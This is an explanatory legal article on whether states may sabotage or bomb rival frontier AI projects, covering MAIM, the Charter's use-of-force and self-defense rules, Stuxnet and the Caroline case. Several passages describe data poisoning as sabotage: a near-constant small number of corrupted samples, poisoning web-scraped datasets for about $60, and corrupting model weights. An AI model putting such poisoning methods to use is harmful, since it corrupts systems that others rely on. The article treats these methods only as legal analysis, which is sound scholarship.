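# International Law on Preventive Force and Sabotage Against Foreign AI Programs

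## What kinds of attack on AI programs are proposed, and which rules apply?

International law limits what one state may do to stop another from building a technology it fears. The main rule is in the United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty in which states gave up the threat and use of force against one another, with a few exceptions. States have argued over those exceptions ever since, in disputes over invasions, support for rebels and, from the 1980s, air strikes on nuclear reactors. The newest dispute concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2025 several strategists, most of them American, have written that a state might have to sabotage or even bomb a rival's most advanced AI project before it succeeds. No international court has ruled on such an attack, so lawyers have to reason from older rules and cases.

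AI programs depend on physical infrastructure. Companies train the most capable systems, known as frontier models, by running huge amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while the model adjusts to what it processes. The chips sit in data centers, which are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Anyone who wants to stop the work can target the supply of chips, the training data, the machines, the people or the building, and the law treats these options very differently.

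### Who proposes such attacks

The best-known proposal, from March 2025, is a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It came from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would strike first because both would perish. The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three argue that a state rushing to build it could lose control of the system and put every other state at risk, or keep control and gain something that threatens its rivals' survival. Rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project early, by means ranging from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical damage that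 disables the data center. In the proposers' view, if every state knows this, none will try to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue from the history of deterrence, and they present MAIM partly as a description of how the leading AI powers already stand towards each other. Describing that situation requires no legal justification, but a government that adopted MAIM as policy would need one, and two features of the proposal make it hard to find. First, the sabotage would respond to an AI project, when the rival may not have attacked anyone. Second, deterrence works only if the rival knows of the threat, and the UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use.

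*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought the subject into the newspapers. Its author, Jacob Stokes, advised Joe Biden when Biden was vice-president. Stokes takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting that it will arrive, and asks what Washington and Beijing would do in four situations: both are pursuing it, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it.

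The former Obama official quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* says a "laggard state", one that has fallen behind, could sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. His last option, quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, is "kinetic attacks, meaning destroying things with missiles and bombs", which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, this is because states already accept them, up to a point, as normal practice below the threshold of war, whereas bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

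The headlines went further than Stokes did. Both Wilkins and TechRadar present him as assuming that AGI is inevitable. TechRadar also has him urging the United States to commit sabotage, but the passage Wilkins quotes describes what a lagging state could try. CNAS's report recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It separately recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. At an online event, reported in Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, Stokes said that the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, among others, should look at such scenarios. He wants Washington to start assessing what intelligence would justify the harsher measures. Such planning is far from an order to strike, but it matters legally because a government that decides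 in advance what would justify an attack is also deciding, knowingly or not, how it reads the Charter.

Stokes also gives some of the best reasons to doubt the case for an early attack, which relies heavily on the assumption that one side will cross a visible line and win everything. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would first have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which would not always work. He also accepts that AGI may emerge gradually, without anyone being able to observe the moment it arrives.

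China's state-run Global Times replied quickly with *Military strikes on China's data centers*, which called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be next once somebody labels them a strategic threat. The UN Charter already covers an air strike by one state on another, so terrorism is the wrong legal category. The warning about other countries is the better complaint. TechRadar asks whether China may bomb American data centers if the United States may bomb Chinese ones out of fear. Legal rules on force apply to every state alike, so a government that argues the law permits an attack on Beijing's program must accept that it also permits one on Washington's.

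Attack is only one of the approaches strategists propose. CNAS (2025) described a debate with a crash program to build AGI first at one extreme and "military preemption" to ensure that nobody builds it at the other, and objected that this framing leaves out the more careful discussion in between. The word "preemption" also blurs the legal distinction between anticipatory self-defense against an imminent attack and preventive force against a danger that may arise later. Most of what the strategists describe is preventive. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), at the research institute RAND, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the United States could ride out a rival's advance without disrupting its own progress. If such a strategy is workable, a state that could have protected itself peacefully will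 find it harder to argue legally that it had to use force.

Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* advises that if much of an economy comes to depend on a few dozen giant data centers, planners will have to protect them from sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026.

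### The Charter rules

States make international law mainly through treaties, which bind the states that join them, and custom, which binds states generally. Custom develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. The ban on force exists in both forms. The treaty rule is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which forbids members to threaten or use force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state, or in any other way inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations.

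The ban on force is also part of customary law. This became important in 1986, when the International Court of Justice decided a case that Nicaragua had brought against the United States for mining its harbors and arming rebels. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties, so the judges could not apply the Charter as a treaty. They applied the customary ban instead and found that the United States had broken it. Many lawyers also call the ban, or at least its core, a peremptory norm, which no treaty or excuse can set aside.

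The Charter contains two working exceptions to its ban on force. One is self-defense, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council at once, and customary law also requires its force to be necessary and proportionate. On the prevailing view, only a grave use of force counts as an armed attack, so a state can suffer an unlawful use of force that is too slight to justify using force in self-defense. The United States has long rejected that distinction. Most of the argument about AI is over whether the right also covers an attack that has not yet begun. Lawyers usually start with the Caroline standard, a strict formula from the 1840s.

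The other exception is force authorized by the Security Council. The Council may authorize force if it finds that a situation threatens the peace, as it did in 1990 against Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The permanent members are France, Russia, the United Kingdom, and the two countries that lead the world in AI, China and the United States.

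Consent differs from both because a foreign military operation on a country's soil does not breach the ban in the first place if that country's government agrees to it and the foreign forces stay within what the government agreed to. In 2014, for example, Iraq asked for American help against the Islamic State group. A government is unlikely to invite an air raid on its own flagship AI project. Whether it could consent in advance by treaty is unsettled, and a draft treaty on superintelligence already exists.

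The International Court of Justice, the main judicial organ of the United Nations, ruled in the Nicaragua case. It decides disputes between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and its judgments bind only those two states. It also gives UN bodies advisory opinions, which carry weight but are not binding. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom now accepts the court's jurisdiction in general terms. The United States withdrew its acceptance during its dispute with Nicaragua. The court would therefore very probably never hear a case about an American strike on a Chinese data center, or a Chinese strike on an American one. Other governments, the Security Council and scholars would judge whether the strike was legal, which is why states' reactions to past strikes matter so much in this area of law.

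### Starting force, fighting, and answering for a wrong

The rules discussed so far determine whether a state may use force at all. A separate body of rules, the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties fight once a conflict has begun. Its main treaties are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their protocols. Attackers must aim only at fighters and military objectives, spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. These rules bind both sides equally, regardless of which side was entitled to use force. A state acting in self-defense can therefore commit a war crime, and an aggressor can strike a target that these rules allow. A missile strike on a data center must be lawful under both the UN Charter and the law of armed conflict.

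The law of state responsibility applies to the breach of any international obligation, including those unrelated to force. Its standard text is a set of articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission finished in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaks a rule that binds it. The conduct of its soldiers and spies always counts, and that of private hackers counts if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A responsible state must stop the breach and repair the harm.

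The same articles list the circumstances that excuse a breach, two of which could matter for sabotage. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful act. The plea of necessity excuses the breach of an obligation when the breach was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. (Necessity is also one of the conditions of self-defense, where it means that no peaceful means would have stopped the attack.) Neither excuse covers a use of force that Article 2(4) forbids, so a state can invoke them for an act of sabotage only if the act is not such a use of force.

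International law also restricts acts that fall short of force. The most important rule is non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another on matters the other is free to decide, such as its economic system or foreign policy. There are also treaties on trade, human rights and many other subjects.

### Two states and five acts

Suppose States A and B are at peace. In State B, a private company is training a frontier model in a large data center outside a mid-sized city. State B's government backs the project and hopes to use the model in its armed forces and its economy. Part of the data center serves ordinary customers, including a hospital network. State A's intelligence service believes the model may prove far more capable than anything State A has. State A's leaders fear State B will either lose control of the model or use it to dominate everyone else. State B has not attacked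 or threatened anyone. It has not agreed to any foreign operation on its soil, and the Security Council has not acted.

State A considers five acts. It could ban the export of advanced chips to State B, as the United States has partly done to China. It could poison the training data by slipping in corrupted samples so that the model learns something false or harmful. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed stayed almost constant regardless of the training set's size, so this kind of sabotage would take few resources. State A could send malware that wrecks the chips or the cooling equipment. It could have agents kill the company's chief scientist, a civilian; the example includes this because states have killed scientists in other countries' weapons programs. Or it could fire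 missiles at the data center.

| Act by State A | What happens in State B | Rules that govern it | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export ban | The company cannot buy the chips; nothing breaks | Trade treaties and their security exceptions; non-intervention; otherwise retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act | Whether State A has promised not to restrict this trade |
| Data poisoning | The model comes out faulty; the machines still run | Non-intervention and State B's sovereignty; Article 2(4) if the effects are grave enough; state responsibility and its excuses | Whether harm to data and software can amount to coercion or to force |
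| Malware that destroys hardware | Chips or cooling equipment are ruined | Article 2(4) and Article 51; state responsibility; possibly the law of armed conflict | The scale and effects of the damage, including any harm to the hospitals |
| Killing the chief scientist | A civilian dies on State B's territory | Article 2(4) and State B's sovereignty; human rights law; the law of armed conflict if the two states are fighting | Whether an armed conflict exists, and whether the scientist is a lawful target in it |
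| Missile strike | The building is destroyed and people probably die | Article 2(4), Article 51 and the Security Council's powers; the law of armed conflict | Whether State B has launched an armed attack or is about to, and whether the data center is a military objective |

The rows are ordered roughly by physical violence, as are the options in MAIM and Stokes. A less violent attack may still do more harm. For example, a poisoned model that State B later installs in its hospitals could kill more people than a missile that hits an empty hall. The rules on force developed around weapons that cause visible damage.

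## Which acts of sabotage count as a use of force, and are the others lawful?

The UN Charter does not define force. Governments rejected a proposal to include economic coercion when they drafted the Charter in San Francisco in 1945, and they rejected the idea again while negotiating the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations. The US Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) likewise excludes economic coercion and hardship. State A's ban on chip exports is therefore not force, even if it ruins State B's company, whereas firing a missile is. Malware and poisoned data fall between these two cases, and no treaty settles whether they count as force.

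### Two thresholds

Lawyers start from the Nicaragua case, in which the United States claimed that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels Nicaragua had allegedly armed. The International Court of Justice (1986) therefore had to decide what kind of act entitles a state to fight back. It distinguished the "most grave" uses of force, which are armed attacks, from lesser ones. Sending an armed band across a border counted as an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it more than a frontier incident had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support was not an armed attack, though it could be a use of force or an unlawful intervention.

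Because of the gap between the two thresholds, State B may have no right to answer with missiles if State A's malware wrecks only a few machines. The United States does not recognize this gap, a position that Michael Schmitt, an American international lawyer, calls unique and less supportable in *Cyber Symposium*, a 2022 post on the West Point law blog Articles of War. On the American reading, the United States could answer the destruction of its chips with military force if the response was necessary and proportionate, but China could do the same if American sabotage broke Chinese hardware.

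Schmitt also directed the project that applied the court's test to cyber operations. After cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007, a NATO-accredited research center in Tallinn brought together experts who published the nonbinding Tallinn Manual in 2013 and a larger second edition in 2017. The court had used the phrase "scale and effects" only for armed attacks, but the Tallinn Manual also applies it to the lower threshold for a use of force. A cyber operation meets that threshold if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as a use of force. Australia, Canada, Estonia and Germany have since published positions with similar wording.

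Death, injury and physical damage make the easy cases, unless the damage is trivial. An earlier edition of the congressional briefing, Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2023), lists examples from the American lawyer Harold Koh: a cyberattack that triggers a nuclear meltdown, opens a dam above a town or makes airliners crash. For operations with no such results, the Tallinn experts proposed eight factors that governments would probably weigh:

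- how severe the harm is
- how soon it follows
- how directly it follows
- how deeply the operation intrudes
- whether anyone can measure the effects
- whether the operation has a military character
- how closely a state is involved
- whether the law generally permits acts of that kind

The experts offered these as a forecast of how governments would react and did not claim that they were legal criteria.

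Most of the factors weigh against treating data poisoning as a use of force. The harm may appear months later, after a corrupted sample has affected a trained model and the model has affected someone's decision, and State B may never be able to measure it. The involvement of State A's intelligence service and any military use of the model weigh in favor. Under this test, sabotage that works slowly and leaves little trace is less likely to count as force, even if the eventual damage is large.

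### Stuxnet

The closest thing to a test case is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010. It got into the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and varied the speed of the centrifuges until they failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts, working from UN inspectors' records, estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

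The first Tallinn Manual classed Stuxnet as a use of force. Some of its experts thought that the damage to the centrifuges also made it an armed attack, unless whoever launched it could justify it as anticipatory self-defense. But Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, note in Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) that no state has asserted that Stuxnet was a use of force.

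Iran may have stayed silent to hide its losses or avoid pressure to retaliate, and governments with their own cyber programs had little reason to propose a strict rule. Because the silence has several possible motives, it is poor evidence of custom either way. The view that Stuxnet was a use of force comes from the Tallinn experts' test and from scholars, not from any official accusation.

### Machines that stop but do not break

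Much sabotage of an AI program would leave the equipment intact. Malware could lock the operators out, erase a half-trained model, or stop the cooling, though chips that lose cooling would normally shut themselves down before they burned. Lawyers disagree about whether any of this can count as a use of force.

France wrote in 2019 that it does not rule out treating a cyber operation as a use of force even if it has no physical effects. It would look at who was behind the operation, how far they got into the system and what they were aiming at. One of its examples is penetrating military systems to weaken French defenses. Norway wrote in 2021 that digital sabotage could be a use of force if it severely disrupts a public or private power grid or telecommunications network, and that sabotage of the banking system could be too.

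Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, finds that a growing number of states accept that harm to networks and data counts as force when its effects match those of a traditional attack. The European Union took this view in a 2024 declaration. Buchan agrees and would include operations that impair a computer's functioning or that change or delete data. He would exclude purely economic harm, such as a stock market crash, because he reads Article 2(4) as a ban on violence.

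Buchan also thinks that the harm must be serious, although some scholars apply the ban to even the slightest force. To judge seriousness, he quotes a position adopted by the African Union in 2024 that lists the duration of an attack, the targets and their location, the weapons and the extent of the damage as factors. Under those factors, an hour's outage at State B's data center would hardly count as force, but the loss of a model that took months to train might. He adds that merely planting malware in another state's systems is not a use of force, though it may be an unlawful threat.

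Governments have said even less about when a non-destructive operation becomes an armed attack. The Netherlands noted in 2019 that there was no international consensus on the question. France would count operations that cause significant economic damage, and Singapore would, in some limited circumstances, count those that cause a sustained outage of its critical infrastructure. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether a hack that crashed the New York Stock Exchange would qualify. According to the survey in Articles of War, most states have not addressed either this threshold or the one for a use of force, so the French, Norwegian and Singaporean statements suggest where the law may be heading but are far from settled custom.

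Under MAIM, sabotage would start small and escalate. The Tallinn experts agreed that related incidents could together form an armed attack if the same state was behind them all, though Schmitt still lists the point as unsettled. If the experts are right, keeping each operation minor would not guarantee that State A stays below the threshold.

### Coercion in matters a state may decide for itself

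Sabotage that does not count as a use of force can still violate the rule of non-intervention. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that a state breaks this rule when it uses coercion on a matter that the target state is free to decide.

State B's AI program almost certainly satisfies the element of free choice. In the same judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice placed domestic policy within a state's exclusive jurisdiction so long as it breaks no international obligation. The court also dismissed as irrelevant an American complaint about Nicaragua's military build-up, because no rule limits a state's armaments except rules that the state has accepted. By the same reasoning, State B may build a frontier model, even for its army, unless it has agreed not to. A private company is building the model, but the government backs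 the project as national policy.

Coercion is much harder to define. On a narrow reading, it means pressure on a government to do something or refrain from it. A government cannot give in to pressure it does not know about, so secret poisoning would fall outside the rule. Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, argued in 2022 for a wider reading, in which coercion also includes depriving a state of control over matters it is free to decide. If State B's models keep failing because State A keeps corrupting them, State B has arguably lost that control. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, doubts that Britain's approach covers this case, because covert manipulation of training data leaves the government free to choose its policy.

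I think whether the sabotage is coercive probably depends on State A's purpose. Kurosaki's doubt is reasonable if State A only wants to gain a few months. But MAIM's stated aim is to make the rival abandon its bid for superintelligence. That means pressuring a government to drop a policy it is entitled to pursue, which looks like coercion even on the narrow reading. Stating the aim openly helps deter the rival, but it also makes the sabotage harder to defend under this rule.

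### Is sovereignty itself a rule?

Many intrusions involve neither force nor coercion. Whether they are lawful depends on whether state sovereignty creates a binding rule that one state breaks merely by entering another's computers, and governments disagree about this. Since 2018, Britain has declined to accept that such a rule yet exists for cyberspace. Kurosaki, who teaches international law at Tohoku University in Japan, connects this position with the work of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which such a rule would restrict. The United States has avoided a clear answer and says only that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances".

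France and the African Union take the opposite view. The African Union's position of January 2024, adopted on behalf of 55 states, is that any unauthorized access by a state to computer infrastructure on another's territory is unlawful, whatever the effects. Austria extended the idea to industrial espionage that year. Most Western states and Japan take a middle position. Like the second Tallinn Manual, they accept sovereignty as a rule but require physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions for a violation.

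Most later statements have added to the number of states that treat sovereignty as binding. In July 2025, Thailand affirmed that sovereignty applies in full to state activities in cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026) reports that governments at the United Nations had moved on from debating whether international law applies to debating how it applies. A new UN body, the Global Mechanism, took up the subject in 2026, though the United States opposed giving it a separate group on international law. By the Council of Europe's count, only 35 states and two international organizations have published a position of any kind.

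Kurosaki believes that custom is moving towards the French and African view and that AI may speed this up. Britain and the United States now describe AI infrastructure as a strategic asset, yet their legal positions give them little basis for calling a quiet intrusion into it unlawful. If a rival poisoned the data that Britain shares with its American and Australian allies for military AI, Britain could not easily claim a breach of sovereignty, and without a breach it would have no right to take countermeasures. Tsvetelina van Benthem notes in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that Britain designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which may affect how obligations of sovereignty apply to them.

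This gives the United Kingdom and the United States a motive to change their positions, but neither had done so when Kurosaki wrote in July 2026. He concedes that a majority of states cannot create customary law by declaration alone, and that the practice of the states most affected counts heavily. China and Russia champion sovereignty, but Western governments accuse them of breaking into foreign networks. They deny it, which weakens the rule less than claiming a right to do it would. The strict view of sovereignty has gained support, but the states best able to sabotage an AI program have not clearly accepted it.

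### The argument that poisoning can be lawful

Corn and Jensen (2023) argue in their chapter *“Attacking” Big Data* that the United States could sabotage China's AI development without breaking any rule of international law. In their view, China's research is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack or an imminent one, so the United States cannot claim self-defense. In most cases the research is not an unlawful intervention either, which rules out countermeasures. An American operation would therefore have to be lawful without either justification.

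Corn and Jensen think data poisoning could meet this condition. It would probably not be a use of force. Whether it was intervention would depend on the intended outcome. The operation might be coercive if Washington meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. The source of the data and its value at that stage of development would also matter. Corn and Jensen also find no rule that bans cyber sabotage as such, just as none bans espionage as such. They conclude that carefully designed operations could lawfully slow China down, but add that they are not advocating them.

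Sabotage is less comparable to espionage than it seems, because it damages its target, while copying a file leaves the original working. Corn and Jensen cite earlier cases of peacetime sabotage, including rigged software that the United States is said to have passed to the Soviet Union in the 1980s. But governments usually carry out such operations in secret and claim no right to do so. In the Nicaragua case, the judges held that prohibited interventions could help change the law if states justified them by a new right or exception, and found that states had not done this. A history of secret sabotage is therefore weak evidence that sabotage is lawful.

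Corn and Jensen can reply that a state needs no permission where no rule forbids the act, but this works only if sovereignty is not such a rule. Their chapter covers sovereignty, but the conclusion in the Articles of War summary rests on force and intervention alone. That would be enough on the British view. On the African Union's view, an American agency that broke into a Chinese server to corrupt data would violate international law simply by entering, however precise its tools. On the middle view, the answer depends on whether hidden corruption counts as a loss of functionality, and China might be unable to prove any loss until the model malfunctioned.

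Poisoning need not involve a break-in, however. INSS (2026), from an Israeli security research institute, contrasts it with classic cyber operations because it exploits the ordinary ways developers build models. Companies take much of their training data from the public web, and researchers whom Kurosaki cites showed that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60. State A could put corrupted text on websites it controls and wait for State B's company to copy it. Nobody would enter State B's infrastructure without authorization, so the African Union's wording does not clearly cover the operation. The French position might cover it, because it also mentions effects that a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means.

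Corn and Jensen's argument is therefore strongest for poisoned public data. Bait would be even easier to defend, because if a company left corrupted files on its own servers and a foreign agency stole them, only the agency would have entered a system without authorization. In May 2025, US Representative Darrell Issa asked how data poisoning might be used against foreign actors who spy on American AI companies (*Questions for the Record from Representative Darrell Issa for Dr. Benjamin Jensen*, 2025).

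### Four ways to sabotage State B's program

Poisoned data is the least likely of State A's options to count as force, but that could change if people died, for example because State B's hospitals adopted the model and it gave lethal advice. In judging whether a cyber operation is an armed attack, the Tallinn experts would count all its reasonably foreseeable consequences, such as deaths from drinking water after an attack on a purification plant. Most of them thought that intention made no difference. Many scholars, however, think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force. Buchan argues against them in writing about states whose own AI systems malfunction, but the same disagreement would arise here. State A's position would be weak if it knew that hospitals were likely to use the model.

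Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. State A would normally have to get into the company's systems to corrupt the weights, and on the French and African view that intrusion alone breaches sovereignty. A subtle change would be as hard to prove as poisoned data. Deletion would be obvious, and its gravity would depend largely on backups. Few governments would call the operation force if engineers restored the model the next morning. But if months of computing were permanently lost, State B could argue that the effect was equivalent to destroying machinery. It would have to argue by analogy, because the examples states have given involve power grids, banks and vaccine stocks.

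Destroying the chips or the cooling equipment is the clearest case of force. Malware that burned out thousands of chips would closely resemble Stuxnet and would be force under the Tallinn test. Explosives planted by an agent of State A would also be force, since Article 2(4) covers force by any weapon. Whether the damage was also an armed attack would be disputable, except on the American view. If the malware only stopped the pumps and the chips shut down unharmed, State B would have to rely on newer, less settled positions about lost functionality.

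The legal status of cutting the power depends largely on who else loses electricity. If State A remotely cut power to the data center alone for an afternoon, most Western governments could treat the loss of functionality as a breach of sovereignty, but probably not as a use of force. A long blackout across the city would be far more serious. Norway's position on power grids would then apply, and Singapore's position suggests that a long enough outage could even be an armed attack. Britain might call the blackout an unlawful intervention, since Braverman named energy security and essential medical care among the areas that the rule protects. State B's hospital network also runs on the data center, so even a cut confined to that building could endanger patients.

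## Can a state defend itself against an attack that has not happened?

If State A fires missiles at State B's data center, or burns out its chips with malware, it can justify the attack only as self-defense. Because State B has attacked nobody, State A would have to argue that the right of self-defense covers an attack that has not happened yet. Lawyers who make that argument usually begin with the Caroline case, which arose when British forces destroyed an American steamboat in 1837.

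### The Caroline

In December 1837, after a failed rebellion against British rule in Canada, rebels and American sympathizers held Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River. The Caroline, a privately owned American steamer, carried men and weapons to them. On the night of December 29, a British-Canadian force crossed to the New York shore, where the ship was docked, set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. One American, Amos Durfee, died. Three years later, New York arrested a British subject, Alexander McLeod, and tried him for murder over the raid. Britain and the United States came close to war before a jury acquitted him.

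In 1841 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. He repeated this test to the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, in July 1842. Webster asked why the raiders could not have warned the people on board, waited for daylight or seized the ship. Ashburton accepted Webster's principles and argued that the raid had satisfied them, but Webster never agreed that it had.

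Scholars have long treated this formula as the customary law of self-defense, but its legal status is doubtful. Green collects the objections in *Docking the Caroline*. Governments of the period used force far more freely than the formula allows. Britain, for example, attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807 because Napoleon might have struck from Denmark. Letters between two governments cannot by themselves bind all the others, and Ashburton may have agreed mainly to end the quarrel. States then largely ignored the formula for decades. The International Law Commission raised another doubt in 2001 by writing that Britain's case had really been a plea of necessity, not self-defense.

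Green considers much of this irrelevant, because customary law today depends on what states have accepted since 1945. He therefore concludes that the formula is not itself current law, although it is still a useful guide to it.

The Caroline raid, the leading precedent for anticipatory self-defense, was probably not anticipatory. In *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, Waxman (2018) reviews Canadian law professor Craig Forcese's history of the raid. By the time the Caroline burned, the rebels had already occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland. Forcese concludes that the raid was an attempt to weaken an attack that had been going on for weeks, and Waxman admits that his own earlier accounts got this wrong. Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline*, confines the Caroline formula to the narrower situation where a state cannot or will not stop others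 from using its territory as a base for attacks. His reading matters if the danger is an AI system that State B cannot control.

### Three readings of Article 51

The strict reading takes the words "if an armed attack occurs" literally, so a state may use force only once an attack has occurred. The prominent international lawyers Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup took this view, and *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks 2015) sets out the reasons for it. Other governments can verify an actual attack, which Henkin called "clear, unambiguous, subject to proof, and not easily open to misinterpretation or fabrication", whereas a claim that an attack is coming is a prediction about what another government intends. The strict reading also keeps debate about threats in the Security Council, before anyone uses force.

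Defenders of the strict reading of Article 51 accept that a country need not wait while bombers approach. Brownlie accepted that a state might intercept a fleet on the high seas if the fleet had announced its intention to attack. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli lawyer, would allow force once the other side has committed itself, apparently irrevocably, to an attack. Deeks describes the strict reading as a minority view, but it has more support among governments than that suggests. In 2005 the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than a hundred member states, called Article 51 restrictive and opposed any reinterpretation of it.

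On the imminence reading, a state may also strike first when an attack is about to begin. The best-known statement of this reading is in *A more secure world* (2004), the report of a United Nations panel that Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed after the invasion of Iraq. The panel wrote that a threatened state may act "as long as the threatened attack is imminent, no other means would deflect it" and its action is proportionate. Supporters point out that Article 51 calls the right of self-defense "inherent", and argue that this preserves the right as it stood before 1945, including the Caroline standard. The war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo both cited that standard.

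Supporters also cite state practice. In 1967 Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel met little criticism at the United Nations. Historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack.

Waxman, in a passage that Deeks quotes, gives a practical reason for requiring an attack to be imminent. If a state must wait until a specific attack is about to happen, it has time to try other means, and its opponent's intentions are easier to read by then. For more distant dangers, the High-level Panel told states to take their evidence to the Security Council. It considered unilateral preventive force too great a risk to world order, because a rule that allowed one state to use it would allow all states to.

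The last-chance reading loosens the requirement that an attack be imminent. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the United States claimed a right to act against weapons of mass destruction "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". Several scholars classify that claim as preventive. Michael Schmitt has defended a more careful version, which allows force in the last window of opportunity to stop an opponent that has the intent and capacity to attack. In Deeks's example, a state could bomb another's weapons store if it had concrete intelligence that nuclear weapons were about to go to a terrorist group, but not if it only worried that such a transfer might happen someday.

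Other lawyers would weigh several factors. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a set of principles in 2012 under which imminence depends on:

- how immediate the threat is
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would continue a pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would do
- whether a later opportunity to act effectively, with less harm to bystanders, is likely

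The United States adopted these factors in a 2016 report on its use of force, and the attorneys general of Britain and Australia endorsed a similar approach in 2017. The three governments were responding mainly to terrorism. Bethlehem's principles concern armed groups, and the American report applies his factors to "non-State" opponents. Britain has also kept to the position its attorney general gave the House of Lords in 2004, that international law permits force against an imminent attack but not a more remote threat. Applying the factors to another state's research program would therefore extend them well beyond their original use.

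Those who would loosen the imminence requirement argue that the Caroline standard suits an age when armies took days to assemble. Christopher Greenwood, a British lawyer who later sat on the International Court of Justice, argued that an attack with weapons of mass destruction can count as imminent earlier than a conventional one, because a population has no effective protection once such an attack starts. A court could apply that idea modestly, but if it simply multiplied gravity by probability, the test would have no minimum probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills ten million people has the same expected toll as a certain attack that kills ten thousand. Arguments about superintelligence often have this form, with enormous stakes and a probability that nobody can measure.

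The International Court of Justice has not chosen among the three readings. It came closest in *Armed Activities*, its 2005 judgment on Uganda's military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Uganda said it was responding to attacks rebels had already made, so the judges left open whether a state may respond to an imminent one. But they noted that Uganda's stated security aims were essentially preventive, and held that Article 51 does not allow force "to protect perceived security interests" outside its strict limits. They added that a state with such concerns had other means available, above all the Security Council. State A's fear that it will fall behind State B looks very much like a perceived security interest.

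### Necessity and proportionality

Even a state entitled to defend itself must meet the customary conditions of necessity (peaceful means would not be enough) and proportionality. Both appear in Webster's questions about the warning, the daylight and the seizure of the ship.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that American action against Nicaragua was not necessary to stop the main rebel offensive in El Salvador, because it began months after El Salvador's government had beaten that offensive back. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the court considered American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf. The United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but never about military activity on the platforms, which suggested to the court that destroying them had not been necessary. A government that attacked State B's model without ever having complained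 to State B about it would face the same objection.

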